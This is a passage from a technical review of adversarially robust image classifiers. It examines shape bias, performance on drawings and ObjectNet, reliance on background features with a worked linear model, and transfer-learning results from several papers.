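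Their third alteration does the opposite. It cuts a picture into a grid of 4, 16 or 64 pieces and shuffles them, which destroys the overall shape but keeps most of the texture. A network that relies on shape should do badly here. Chen and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet together with three that remove texture, using only pictures that both versions of an architecture had originally classified correctly. Each cell gives the standard network's accuracy and then the robust one's:

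| Alteration | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pieces | 34.6 → 16.9% | 49.7 → 31.2% | 58.0 → 34.5% |
| Restyled texture | 6.3 → 9.1% | 13.7 → 12.5% | 10.7 → 15.6% |
| Pure black and white | 20.1 → 35.3% | 43.5 → 44.6% | 17.0 → 53.9% |
| Silhouette | 7.7 → 9.3% | 10.2 → 24.1% | 4.0 → 22.3% |

All three robust networks did much worse than their standard counterparts on pictures cut into shuffled pieces. Chen and colleagues write that robust networks were better on all three kinds of picture without natural texture, but the robust GoogLeNet was not better on restyled pictures. The two papers give good evidence that adversarial training itself moves a network from texture towards shape, because they compare networks with the same architecture and, as predicted, the robust ones generally do better when texture is removed and worse when shape is removed.

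Even so, the robust ResNet-50 recognises only 22% of the silhouettes. It usually follows shape when shape and texture conflict, but it is still poor at recognising an object from its outline alone. Shape bias measures only how often a model follows shape over texture, so a high shape bias does not guarantee that the model can recognise drawings accurately.

### Do shape and frequency predict accuracy on drawings?

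Hendrycks and colleagues tested a related idea, the texture-bias hypothesis, which holds that convolutional networks are less robust because they rely on texture. If this is right, training that makes texture unreliable should help with renditions. As expected, style transfer and DeepAugment both clearly raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R.

But AugMix, which does not target texture, helped almost as much as DeepAugment. The two methods affect texture quite differently, since Gavrikov and Keuper measured a shape bias of 0.30 for AugMix and 0.39 for DeepAugment, compared with 0.21 for the standard network. The results support the hypothesis, but they fit equally well with the view that varied training pictures help in general.

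Gavrikov and Keuper looked for a relationship across many more networks. They tested 48 ResNet-50s, all trained without outside data, and prepared the test images identically for each. The collection includes the series with increasing adversarial budgets, networks trained with various augmentations, self-supervised networks and several modern training recipes. Using a single architecture avoids a problem in earlier studies, which often compared different architectures that can differ in both shape bias and accuracy for unrelated reasons.

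Gavrikov and Keuper ranked the networks by each property and by accuracy, then computed Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. They measured accuracy on unfamiliar styles by averaging results on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and restyled ImageNet pictures. Among networks without adversarial training, this accuracy had a moderate positive correlation with shape bias and with the low-frequency score. Among adversarially trained networks, it rose until shape bias reached about 0.5 and then fell, a pattern that a rank correlation misses. Across all the networks, the low-frequency score had no meaningful correlation with this accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper concluded that no single property they tested can explain how well a network generalizes.

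However, they correlated shape bias with raw accuracy, and a larger adversarial budget also lowers clean accuracy. Effective robustness ρ separates the two effects. Their published accuracies allow a rough calculation, using the trend lines through the 13 standard convolutional networks of the 2023 benchmark:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ρ | ImageNet-Sketch | ρ |
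|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO (self-supervised) | 0.18 | 75.3% | 30.2% | −4.3 | 18.8% | −3.9 |
| Standard | 0.21 | 76.2% | 36.2% | +0.3 | 24.1% | +0.2 |
| Robust, L∞ 0.5/255 | 0.37 | 73.7% | 39.4% | +7.4 | 24.7% | +4.1 |
| Robust, L∞ 1/255 | 0.45 | 72.0% | 41.0% | +11.5 | 24.5% | +6.0 |
| Robust, L∞ 2/255 | 0.54 | 69.1% | 39.3% | +13.8 | 23.1% | +7.6 |
| Robust, L∞ 4/255 | 0.62 | 63.9% | 38.9% | +19.0 | 21.9% | +10.4 |
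| Robust, L∞ 8/255 | 0.72 | 54.5% | 34.8% | +22.1 | 18.6% | +11.8 |
| Random noise | 0.51 | 67.2% | 36.6% | +13.3 | 20.0% | +6.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8% | 46.8% | +11.5 | 32.6% | +9.3 |
| Style-transferred pictures only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 40.2% | +23.4 | 30.1% | +20.8 |

Among the robust networks, accuracy on renditions peaks at a budget of 1/255, but ρ keeps rising with shape bias instead of following an inverted U. The later decline in accuracy on renditions therefore comes from the loss of clean accuracy. The last part of the rise in ρ is uncertain because it depends on extending the line to clean accuracies below 69.6%, where there are none of the 13 standard networks. The rise to about 14 points at a budget of 2/255 depends little on this extension.

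Networks that never trained on adversarial pictures follow a similar pattern. Training with random noise, training with DeepAugment and AugMix, and adversarial training at 2/255 all give a shape bias of a little over 0.5 and a ρ on renditions of 11 to 14 points. The pattern is loose, though, since AugMix and NoisyMix, another augmentation method, have nearly equal shape biases (0.30 and 0.32) but a ρ on renditions of about 3 and 8 points. The network trained only on style-transferred photographs is a special case because its training pictures already looked somewhat like paintings.

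A correlation with ρ still does not show that shape bias causes the gain. Adversarial training changes many things in a network, and any of them could raise both shape bias and accuracy. The closest to a direct experiment in the collection is a comparison of three ResNet-50s whose augmentation steers them towards shape, texture or a balance of both. The shape-steered network gets 40.6% on ImageNet-R and the texture-steered one 36.8%, as the explanation predicts. But the balanced network gets 40.8% with a slightly lower shape bias than the shape-steered one (0.26 against 0.28), so some use of texture evidently does no harm on renditions.

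Spatial frequency is a weaker candidate explanation than shape, because a network can do well on drawings without giving up fine detail. The network trained on style-transferred pictures has a low-frequency score of 0.56, below the standard network's 0.63, yet it has the highest ρ in the table. Of all 48 networks, the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix is the most accurate on both renditions and sketches, and it relies more on high frequencies than the standard network does. On pictures with only high frequencies left, it keeps 9% of its clean accuracy, while the standard network keeps 1%.

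The benchmark by Liu and colleagues provides similar evidence. Adversarial training lowers the frequency bias of ResNet-50 by 9.3 and that of ConvNeXt-L by only 4.8, but on ImageNet-Sketch the robust ConvNeXt-L has about twice the ρ of the robust ResNet-50. The frequency account also fits sketches poorly in principle, because a low-pass filter blurs thin, sharp pencil lines along with the texture.

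### Robust models and human categorization

Robust networks may do better on drawings because they process images more as people do, since people rely on shape and recognise drawings easily. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reviews several findings that suggest such a similarity. Pictures optimised to change a robust network's internal responses or its answer also affect what people report seeing and activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. In 2020, Tal Golan and colleagues generated small pictures that a robust and a non-robust network classified differently, and people's answers tended to match the robust network's.

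Such results show that robust networks and people share some sensitivities, but not that they place the boundary between, say, lions and golden retrievers in the same place. To test whether they do, Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which two robust networks disagree and asked people to decide. They used four networks from the 2023 benchmark, all trained at L∞ 4/255: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L.

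1. They chose two of the networks, with outputs $f_\theta$ and $f_\phi$, and gave each a different target class, $A$ and $B$, from a list of eight that included lion, race car and container ship.
2. BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, produced candidate pictures $x$. A search procedure adjusted the generator's inputs to make the following quantity small, which requires both networks to be confident in their different answers:

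$$-\log f_\theta(A\mid x) - \log f_\phi(B\mid x).$$

3. They kept three pictures for each combination of networks and classes, 1,008 in total.
4. Sixty participants each saw 168 of the pictures, chose between the two target classes and rated their confidence. Ten people judged each picture.

The networks matched individual participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance level. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' agreement with participants stayed near 50% even on pictures that all ten participants had classified the same way.

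This result follows partly from the design. On every picture a person agrees with exactly one of the two competing networks, so the four networks' scores have to average 50%. One network could still have scored far above the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated choices that followed one network's predictions, that network scored about 86%. The experiment shows that none of the four is much closer to human judgement than the others, but the 50% does not measure how closely robust networks in general match human judgement.

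Their test of 17 other robust networks, which were not used to generate the pictures, is better suited to that question. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The 14-point gap is too large to attribute to differences among people. Networks that resisted attacks better did not agree more with people.

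The experiment tested only robust networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to human judgement than standard training does. The earlier findings suggest that it does, at least for some kinds of picture. Reznik and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the training objective, which doesn't constrain the boundaries between classes for images unlike the training photographs.

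## ObjectNet and the reliance on backgrounds

A network that recognises objects by their shape may still use the background as a cue. Backgrounds are a typical spurious feature because they correlate with the label in the training photographs but do not determine it. ObjectNet deliberately weakens this correlation by randomising rooms, rotations and camera angles.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training makes a network rely more on spurious features, which lowers accuracy wherever the usual correlations fail. This contradicts a common account that adversarial attacks succeed because networks rely on spurious features. On that account, training against attacks should reduce the reliance, and robust models might be expected to do comparatively well on ObjectNet. The paper's tests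 with altered backgrounds support its claim fairly well for L2 training and less clearly for L∞ training. ObjectNet itself is weaker evidence, because low clean accuracy explains most of the robust models' drop in accuracy.

### A linear model with core and spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues start from linear regression, where the effect of adversarial training has an exact formula. The task is to predict a number $Y$ from a list of features $X$:

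$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\mathrm{opt}}\rangle + W.$$

The features follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and $W$ is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The optimal weights $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$ are non-zero only for the core features. The spurious features correlate with the core ones but add no information about $Y$ once the core ones are known. Ordinary training on unlimited data therefore gives the spurious features no weight.

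Adversarial training minimises the average squared error under the worst permitted perturbation:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2\Big].$$

A short derivation removes the maximum:

1. Write $e = Y - \langle X,\theta\rangle$ for the error on the unaltered input. A perturbation δ changes the prediction by $\langle\delta,\theta\rangle$. By Hölder's inequality this change is at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $\tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$. (The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm.)
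2. The worst perturbation pushes the error further in the direction it already has, so $|e|$ becomes $|e|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$.
3. The error is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}})^T\Sigma(\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}})+\sigma_w^2$. Its average absolute value is $c_1\sigma_\theta$, with $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.798$.
4. Squaring, averaging and collecting terms gives

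$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad c_2 = 1-c_1^2\approx 0.363.$$

The loss grows with the ordinary errors, through $\sigma_\theta$, and with the size of the weights, through $\|\theta\|_q$. Slightly larger ordinary errors can therefore still give a lower loss if the weights are smaller, and spurious features sometimes make smaller weights possible.

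Whether they do depends on the attack. Against an L2 attack, the relevant size is the L2 norm of the weights. Against an L1 attack, which limits the sum of all the changes, it is the largest single weight. Splitting one big weight between two features reduces both. Against an L∞ attack, the relevant size is the sum of the absolute weights, which splitting doesn't change.

The difference arises because an L1 or L2 attack has a single budget for all the features, so it must split that budget further when the prediction depends on more of them. An L∞ attack can change every feature by ε at once, so when the prediction depends on another feature, the attack can still change the others just as much.

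### A worked case

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature that copies it exactly both have variance 1, the true weight is 1, $\sigma_w$ is 0.1 and ε is 0.5. Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives the same predictions on unaltered data, so $\sigma_\theta$ is 0.1 in every case and only the norm of the weights matters.

With all the weight on the core feature, every norm equals 1 and the adversarial loss is

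$$0.363\times 0.01 + (0.0798+0.5)^2 \approx 0.340.$$

With the weight split equally, the L2 norm falls to 0.707 and the loss under an L2 attack becomes

$$0.363\times 0.01 + (0.0798+0.3536)^2 \approx 0.191.$$

| Weights (core, spurious) | L1 attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| ½, ½ | 0.112 | 0.191 | 0.340 |

The true minimum has a total weight slightly below 1, because shrinking all the weights also weakens the attack. Using this minimum lowers the two L2 figures to about 0.322 and 0.185 and does not affect the comparison.

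The equal split does worse when the correlation breaks. Suppose that in new data the spurious feature has the same variance but no relation to the core feature. Without any attack, the predictor that uses only the core feature still has an average squared error of 0.01. The error of the equal split rises from 0.01 to 0.51, about half the error of always predicting zero.

Under an L∞ attack, whether a classifier relies on the spurious feature depends on that feature's scale. If its values are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight of ⅓ on it contributes as much to the output as a weight of 1 on the core feature. Moving all the weight to the spurious feature cuts the L∞ loss from 0.340 to 0.064. The attack budget is the same for both features, but it is smaller relative to the spurious feature's values.

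Exact copies are rare in practice, but the argument also holds for imperfect ones. With a correlation of 0.9 and equal scales, giving a quarter of the weight to the spurious feature lowers the L2 adversarial loss from 0.340 to 0.273, while the ordinary squared error rises from 0.010 to 0.023. For L∞ attacks and two features, the loss formula implies that the spurious feature gets weight only if its correlation with the core feature, multiplied by its relative scale, exceeds 1.

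Moayeri and colleagues ran numerical experiments with two core and three spurious features, measuring reliance on the spurious features as their share of the sum of squared weights. This share rose with the attack budget under L1 and L2 attacks. With a large L1 budget, the weights became nearly uniform, so the share settled at the proportion of features that were spurious. Under L∞ attacks, the predictor ignored the spurious features until their scale increased. When random noise disturbed the correlations, predictors that could use all the features consistently degraded more than predictors restricted to the core ones.

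The model differs greatly from an image classifier. It treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, which is roughly right for an object and its background but not for an object and its colour. It also describes the loss over the whole distribution, not training on a limited sample. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge both limits. A third limit matters more for the comparison with standard networks, because ordinary training in this model never uses spurious features, whereas real standard networks do use backgrounds. The theorem therefore shows that adversarial training can create a reliance on spurious features where none existed, but not that it increases an existing one.

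### Tests with altered backgrounds

To measure this in real networks, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 robust models, ten ResNet-18s and ten ResNet-50s. In each group, five models had L2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five had L∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Models at matching steps in the two series have similar clean accuracy (for example, 62.8% for the ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 3 and 63.9% for the one with an L∞ budget of 4/255), so it is reasonable to compare the norms.

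The most direct test of reliance on backgrounds uses ImageNet-9, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. Objects are pasted onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class in one version, and from pictures of a random class in the other. The background gap is the difference between a network's accuracies on the two versions, and it measures how much accuracy the network loses when the background stops matching the object. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the effect of pasting should largely cancel out.

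Nine of the ten L2 models had larger background gaps than the standard networks, but only five of the ten L∞ models did. The gap was 18.9% of the accuracy on matching backgrounds for the ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5, and 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. This is an extreme case, because the budget is higher than usual and the network's clean accuracy is only 56.1%. But the gaps grew almost steadily with the budget, as the theory predicts for L2 attacks.

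The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, and the task is to tell land birds from water birds. The scene matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures but only half of the test pictures. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its features. All ten L2 models and six of the ten L∞ models lost more accuracy on mismatched scenes than the standard network of the same architecture.

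This result depends more on which features were available than on how the original classifier used them. The new linear layer learned from biased pictures, so it would rely on the background whenever the frozen features represented backgrounds more clearly than birds. A robust network that had lost fine details of plumage could therefore produce a large gap even if it had made little use of backgrounds to classify ImageNet.

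A different kind of test adds noise to one region of a picture and records how much accuracy falls. If noise on the object hurts much more than noise on the background, the network relies mainly on the object. Two datasets mark the regions:

- RIVAL10 has outlines of the objects and only ten coarse classes, drawn from 20 ImageNet classes. Each network needs a new linear layer for these classes.
- Salient ImageNet-1M has soft masks over the core regions of ImageNet pictures, so the original 1,000-class networks can take the test unchanged.

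Moayeri and colleagues scaled the results to account for some networks resisting noise better in general. As the L2 budget rose, relative sensitivity to the object fell on both RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M. For L∞ models, it fell only on RIVAL10.

They suggest that feature scale explains the difference. Many of the 1,000 classes have similar backgrounds, so a small change may be enough to make one class's background resemble another's. With only ten classes whose backgrounds differ greatly, the change would have to be large, so an L∞ model could safely use backgrounds. This fits the theory, but they did not measure the scale of the backgrounds, so it remains a conjecture made after seeing the results.

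Low clean accuracy could instead explain several of these findings. Fifteen of the 20 robust models are less accurate on ImageNet than either of the two standard networks in the main comparison. A standard network with low accuracy might also have a large background gap, and controlling for this would have strengthened the case. The difference between the norms is harder to explain this way, because the L2 and L∞ models lost similar amounts of clean accuracy.

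The same paper repeats the tests on six more convolutional architectures. A Wide-ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than the standard network's. The five other architectures, including MobileNet and DenseNet, were trained with an L2 budget of 3 and gave results similar to the main ones. However, some L∞-trained Wide-ResNets had smaller gaps than the standard network. Moayeri and colleagues point out that a less accurate model has less accuracy to lose, but add that their theory cannot explain a genuine reduction.

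They also tested whether the mechanism works in reverse, with a spurious feature making a network harder to attack. They made most CIFAR-10 pictures of five classes redder and most of the other five greener, then gave ResNet-18s ordinary training on them. When the test pictures kept the same pattern of tints, networks trained with a stronger correlation between tint and class were more accurate, and their advantage was up to four times as large under attack as on clean pictures. Changing the brightness instead of the colour had a similar effect.

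The tint changed one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 levels out of 255, which is too large for an attack of a few levels to hide. In the theory's terms, the tint is a large-scale spurious feature, the kind that should help against attacks. The experiment shows that such features exist but not how common they are in ordinary photographs.

### Clean accuracy and the drop on ObjectNet

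For natural photographs, Moayeri and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on ImageNet-C, the synthetic corruption benchmark, was a roughly constant fraction of its ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy on ObjectNet was a smaller fraction of ImageNet accuracy for robust models than for standard ones. They attributed the additional loss to reliance on spurious features, because corruptions affect both object and background, while ObjectNet separates objects from their usual backgrounds.

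The argument assumes that the ratio would stay constant if only clean accuracy changed. Results from Liu and colleagues show that it doesn't:

| Network | Training | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Standard | 69.6% | 10.4% | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 75.9% | 17.9% | 0.24 |
| DenseNet-161 | Standard | 77.4% | 17.8% | 0.23 |
| ResNet-152 | Standard | 78.2% | 20.0% | 0.26 |
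| ConvNeXt-L | Standard | 84.3% | 27.1% | 0.32 |
| ResNet-50 | Robust | 66.1% | 9.1% | 0.14 |
| ConvNeXt-S | Robust | 76.1% | 15.8% | 0.21 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Robust | 78.1% | 17.7% | 0.23 |

Weaker standard networks have much lower ratios. The robust ResNet-50 has a ratio of 0.14, far below the standard ResNet-50's 0.24, but VGG13 has a ratio of 0.15 without adversarial training. Low clean accuracy could therefore account for most of the difference between the two ResNet-50s.

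ImageNet-C is also a poor control, because adversarial training helps with some corruptions, especially noise. In the collection of Taori and colleagues, average accuracy over 38 types of corruption is 55% of clean accuracy for the standard ResNet-50 and 52% for the one trained at L∞ 4/255. Among standard networks, this ratio is much lower when clean accuracy is low, at 41% for VGG13 and 35% for a small SqueezeNet. Robust models that keep a similar ratio to the standard ResNet-50 are therefore doing better on corruptions than their clean accuracy predicts.

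Effective robustness ρ avoids both problems by comparing each model with the logit baseline. The baseline for ObjectNet is a line based on the same 13 standard convolutional networks as for the other test sets. These networks lie between 1.2 points below the line and 1.4 points above it. The line predicts 16.5% accuracy on ObjectNet at the standard ResNet-50's clean accuracy and 9.7% at the robust ResNet-50's. Lower clean accuracy therefore accounts for 6.8 of the 8.8 points between the two networks. The other 2.0 points come from the standard network lying 1.4 points above the line and the robust one 0.6 points below it.

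All 11 robust convolutional networks in the benchmark fall below the line, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Each shortfall is within the scatter of standard models, but 11 on the same side are unlikely to be chance alone. The size of the shortfall depends on the comparison. The robust ConvNeXt-L scores 2.3 points less than the standard ResNet-152, which has the same clean accuracy, but only 0.1 points less than the standard DenseNet-161. Standard ResNets happen to do well on ObjectNet for their clean accuracy, so it is better to compare each family with itself:

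| Family | ρ of standard models (points) | ρ of robust models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, including Wide-ResNet-50 | −0.3 to +1.4 | −1.4 to −0.3 |
| ConvNeXt | −0.8 to −0.6 | −1.2 to −0.9 |
| Swin | −1.2 to −0.8 | −1.9 to −1.1 |
| XCiT | −1.9 to −0.9 | −2.3 to −1.3 |
| ViT | −4.6 to −2.0 | −1.6 to −0.5 |

The penalty is clearest in ResNets, the family in which Moayeri and colleagues found it. It is mostly half a point or less in ConvNeXts and the Swin and XCiT transformers. In plain vision transformers it becomes an advantage, probably because the standard versions are poorly trained. That reversal is why the robust ConvNeXt-S scores 15.8% on ObjectNet, while the standard ViT-B, which has similar clean accuracy, scores 13.2%.

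These values are rough, for the same reasons as on ImageNet-R, but precise enough to rule out an effect close to the 15 to 22 points that robust convolutional networks gain on renditions.

Standard classifiers are still the better choice for ObjectNet-like pictures. Liu and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of 11 architectures, and adversarial training lowered ObjectNet accuracy for all of them. The drop was 0.5 points for ViT-B, 1.6 for ViT-S and between 7.0 and 11.9 for the rest.

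Taori and colleagues found no sign that resistance to attack helps on ObjectNet. In their comparison of all synthetic and natural shifts, ρ under attack and ρ on ObjectNet have a correlation of −0.19 across non-standard models. (A scatter plot in the same paper, based on the drop in accuracy under attack, gives −0.26.) The negative sign is consistent with a small penalty, but a correlation of −0.19 accounts for under 4% of the variation, and the mix of models makes it hard to interpret, as on renditions. Altered brightness, the most predictive synthetic shift for ObjectNet, had a correlation of only 0.48.

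Even if robust models do perform worse on ObjectNet, backgrounds may not be the cause. ObjectNet changes rotation and viewpoint as well as the room, and a chair seen from below has a different outline from one seen at a typical angle. Liu and colleagues suspect viewpoint is the cause, and conclude that the shape-based features of robust models generalise poorly to changes in viewpoint.

The benchmark also includes a viewpoint test, ImageNet-V, with 10,000 pictures of 3D objects from angles that an attack program selected to cause errors. The robust ConvNeXt-S scores 11.0% on it, compared with 12.5% for the standard ResNet-50, and the robust ConvNeXt-L scores 12.8%, compared with 14.8% for the standard ResNet-152. The gaps on ObjectNet are only slightly larger, at 2.1 and 2.3 points. Trouble with unusual viewpoints could therefore explain most of the ObjectNet penalty, so evidence that robust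 models rely more on backgrounds has to come from tests that change only the background, such as ImageNet-9.

### When L∞ training reduces reliance on spurious features

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer an explanation for the mixed L∞ results. They study classification instead of regression, in a setting where an ordinarily trained classifier already uses the spurious feature. Adversarial training can then increase or reduce that use.

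Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two features. The core feature is Gaussian around $y\mu_1$. The spurious feature is Gaussian around $y\mu_2$ with probability ζ and around $-y\mu_2$ otherwise, so ζ measures how biased the data are. At ζ = 0.95 the spurious feature agrees with the label in 95% of examples, as the scenes do in Waterbirds. The separability of feature $n$, with covariance $\Sigma_n$, is

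$$m_n = \mu_n^T\,\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n,$$

which is large if the feature's two clusters lie far apart compared with their spread.

Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes with every update, so Wang and colleagues replace it with two stages. They first fit a linear classifier to clean data. They then perturb the data once to attack that classifier and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They compare the two classifiers on clean, balanced data, where the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time.

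They found three patterns:

- L2 perturbations brought no consistent improvement.
- With moderately biased data, L∞ perturbations improved accuracy on balanced data over a broad range of separabilities.
- With severely biased data, L∞ perturbations helped if the core feature was the more separable one and hurt if the spurious feature was.

A simplified calculation with averages shows why. Let both features be single numbers with variance 1, with $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 2$, so that the spurious feature is easier to separate. The core feature's average signal in favour of the correct label is 1. The spurious feature's is $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$, because examples in which it disagrees with the label count against it. An L∞ perturbation of 0.1 takes 0.1 from each signal:

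| Bias ζ | Core signal | Spurious signal | Share of core signal lost | Share of spurious signal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 10% | 5.6% |
| 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 10% | 12.5% |

At ζ = 0.95 the spurious feature loses a smaller share of its signal than the core feature, which makes it relatively more useful to the second classifier. At ζ = 0.70 it loses the larger share, so the second classifier should shift towards the core feature. An L2 perturbation instead reduces each feature's signal in proportion to its weight in the first classifier. That classifier gives the spurious feature less weight, relative to its average signal, than the core feature, so the core feature always loses the larger share. This agrees with the lack of any consistent gain under L2.

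L∞ perturbations favour the spurious feature when $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$ is larger than $\mu_1$. Since $2\zeta-1$ is the correlation between the spurious attribute and the label, this is the same rule as in the two-feature regression, where the correlation times the relative scale must exceed 1. The two theories differ mainly below that threshold. There, L∞ training in the regression model leaves the spurious feature unused, as ordinary training does, while in the classification model it reduces a reliance that ordinary training had created. Some of the L∞-trained Wide-ResNets seemed to show this reduction on ImageNet-9.

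The evidence so far is entirely synthetic. Wang and colleagues checked their results with linear classifiers on two-dimensional Gaussian data and found the same patterns with both the two-stage scheme and ordinary adversarial training, which computes a new attack at each step. Their theoretical maps use an attack budget of only 0.01, for feature means between 0.5 and 3, so they show the effect of very mild attacks. The researchers also note that separability is hard to measure or adjust in real images, and without knowing it, the theory cannot predict whether a particular L∞ model will rely more or less on backgrounds. The bias is easier to control, so adversarially training whole networks on versions of Waterbirds with 70% and 95% matching scenes would test whether L∞ training helps in one case and hurts in the other.

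## Results of transfer to new tasks

Robust networks do worse than standard ones on ObjectNet but often do better in transfer to new tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. The widest margins come from tiny images enlarged to ImageNet size. On sharp photographs, training with the usual perturbation budget mostly lowers accuracy, and smaller budgets usually raise it by a few points at most.

### Twelve classification tasks

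Hadi Salman, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues ran the broadest experiment for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* in 2020. They pretrained four architectures on ImageNet: a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50, and versions of the ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. Each architecture had one standard version and nine robust ones, with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. In the fixed-feature runs, they trained the new last layer for 150 passes through the new dataset. The rest of the network was frozen, except that its batch normalization layers kept updating their means and variances, so the features could adapt slightly to the new pictures. The full-network runs used the same settings.

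The accuracies below compare the best standard network with the best robust one for each task, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | Fixed features (%), standard → robust | Full network (%), standard → robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs, 100 classes) | 60.1 → 81.2 | 86.2 → 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs, 10 classes) | 81.3 → 95.5 | 97.7 → 98.7 |
| Cars (196 models) | 44.5 → 51.4 | 91.4 → 91.4 |
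| Aircraft (100 models) | 38.5 → 44.2 | 86.2 → 86.3 |
| Food (101 dishes) | 65.7 → 69.3 | 88.6 → 89.1 |
| SUN397 (397 kinds of scene) | 56.0 → 58.8 | 63.9 → 65.0 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.0 → 92.5 | 94.9 → 95.7 |
| Birdsnap (500 bird species) | 48.4 → 50.8 | 75.9 → 76.4 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.9 → 85.2 | 86.5 → 87.9 |
| Flowers (102 species) | 91.8 → 92.1 | 97.1 → 96.9 |
| Pets (37 breeds) | 91.9 → 92.1 | 94.4 → 94.4 |
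| DTD (47 kinds of texture) | 70.3 → 70.4 | 76.1 → 77.1 |

The average gain is 5.2 points with fixed features, and the two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the total. The average gain falls to 0.8 points with full-network training, presumably because the standard network can learn whatever its features lacked. The remaining differences on Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets are too small to distinguish from chance.

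L∞ training helps on the CIFAR datasets too. With fixed features, a ResNet-50 trained at L∞ 8/255 reached 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.2% for the standard network.

### What choosing the best ε does to the comparison

Each robust score in the table is the best of 36 networks (four architectures with nine budgets each), while each standard score is the best of four. The more candidates there are, the higher the best one will score by luck alone. If nine equally good networks varied at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best would score about 1.5 points above their mean on average.

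Salman and colleagues guarded against this by choosing ε with one set of random seeds and measuring accuracy with another. That removes luck in training the new layer but not in pretraining, because there seems to have been only one pretrained network for each architecture and budget. They also mention no validation images separate from the test images, so they may have chosen ε using test accuracy.

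The detailed results for ResNet-50 alone give a cleaner comparison. The table shows fixed-feature accuracy in per cent. For the last two columns, Salman and colleagues shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it again before using it:

| Task | Standard | Robust, ε = 3 | Best robust (its ε) | Shrunk: standard | Shrunk: robust, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 57.9 | 79.4 | 79.4 (3) | 58.0 | 79.5 |
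| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 94.8 | 94.8 (3) | 79.6 | 94.8 |
| Aircraft | 37.3 | 39.3 | 41.8 (1) | 15.9 | 28.6 |
| Cars | 44.5 | 40.3 | 47.3 (0.5) | 13.2 | 24.2 |
| Caltech-101 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 91.1 (1) | 56.6 | 78.9 |
| DTD | 68.1 | 59.6 | 70.2 (0.01) | 41.3 | 43.8 |
| Birdsnap | 48.4 | 37.1 | 49.2 (0.1) | 13.9 | 23.0 |
| Food | 65.5 | 58.9 | 66.0 (0.05) | 36.5 | 46.5 |
| Pets | 90.9 | 82.5 | 91.3 (0.03) | 54.0 | 69.4 |
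| Caltech-256 | 82.2 | 75.4 | 82.5 (0.05) | 42.7 | 59.8 |
| SUN397 | 54.7 | 49.3 | 54.8 (0.01) | 23.6 | 33.9 |
| Flowers | 91.3 | 86.5 | 91.3 (0.1) | 66.7 | 78.3 |

At ε = 3, the usual L2 budget on ImageNet, the robust ResNet-50 beats the standard one on only three of the twelve tasks in their original form and scores 1.5 to 11.3 points lower on the other nine. With the best budget for each task, the robust network gains 2 to 5 points on Aircraft, Cars, Caltech-101 and DTD, and less than a point on the last six tasks in the table.

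Some of these smaller gains are probably due to chance. On DTD, accuracy is highest at a budget of 0.01, which hardly differs from standard training, and falls back to 67.5% at 0.03. The gains on Aircraft look more reliable, since ResNet-50 stays above 41% at three neighbouring budgets (0.25, 0.5 and 1).

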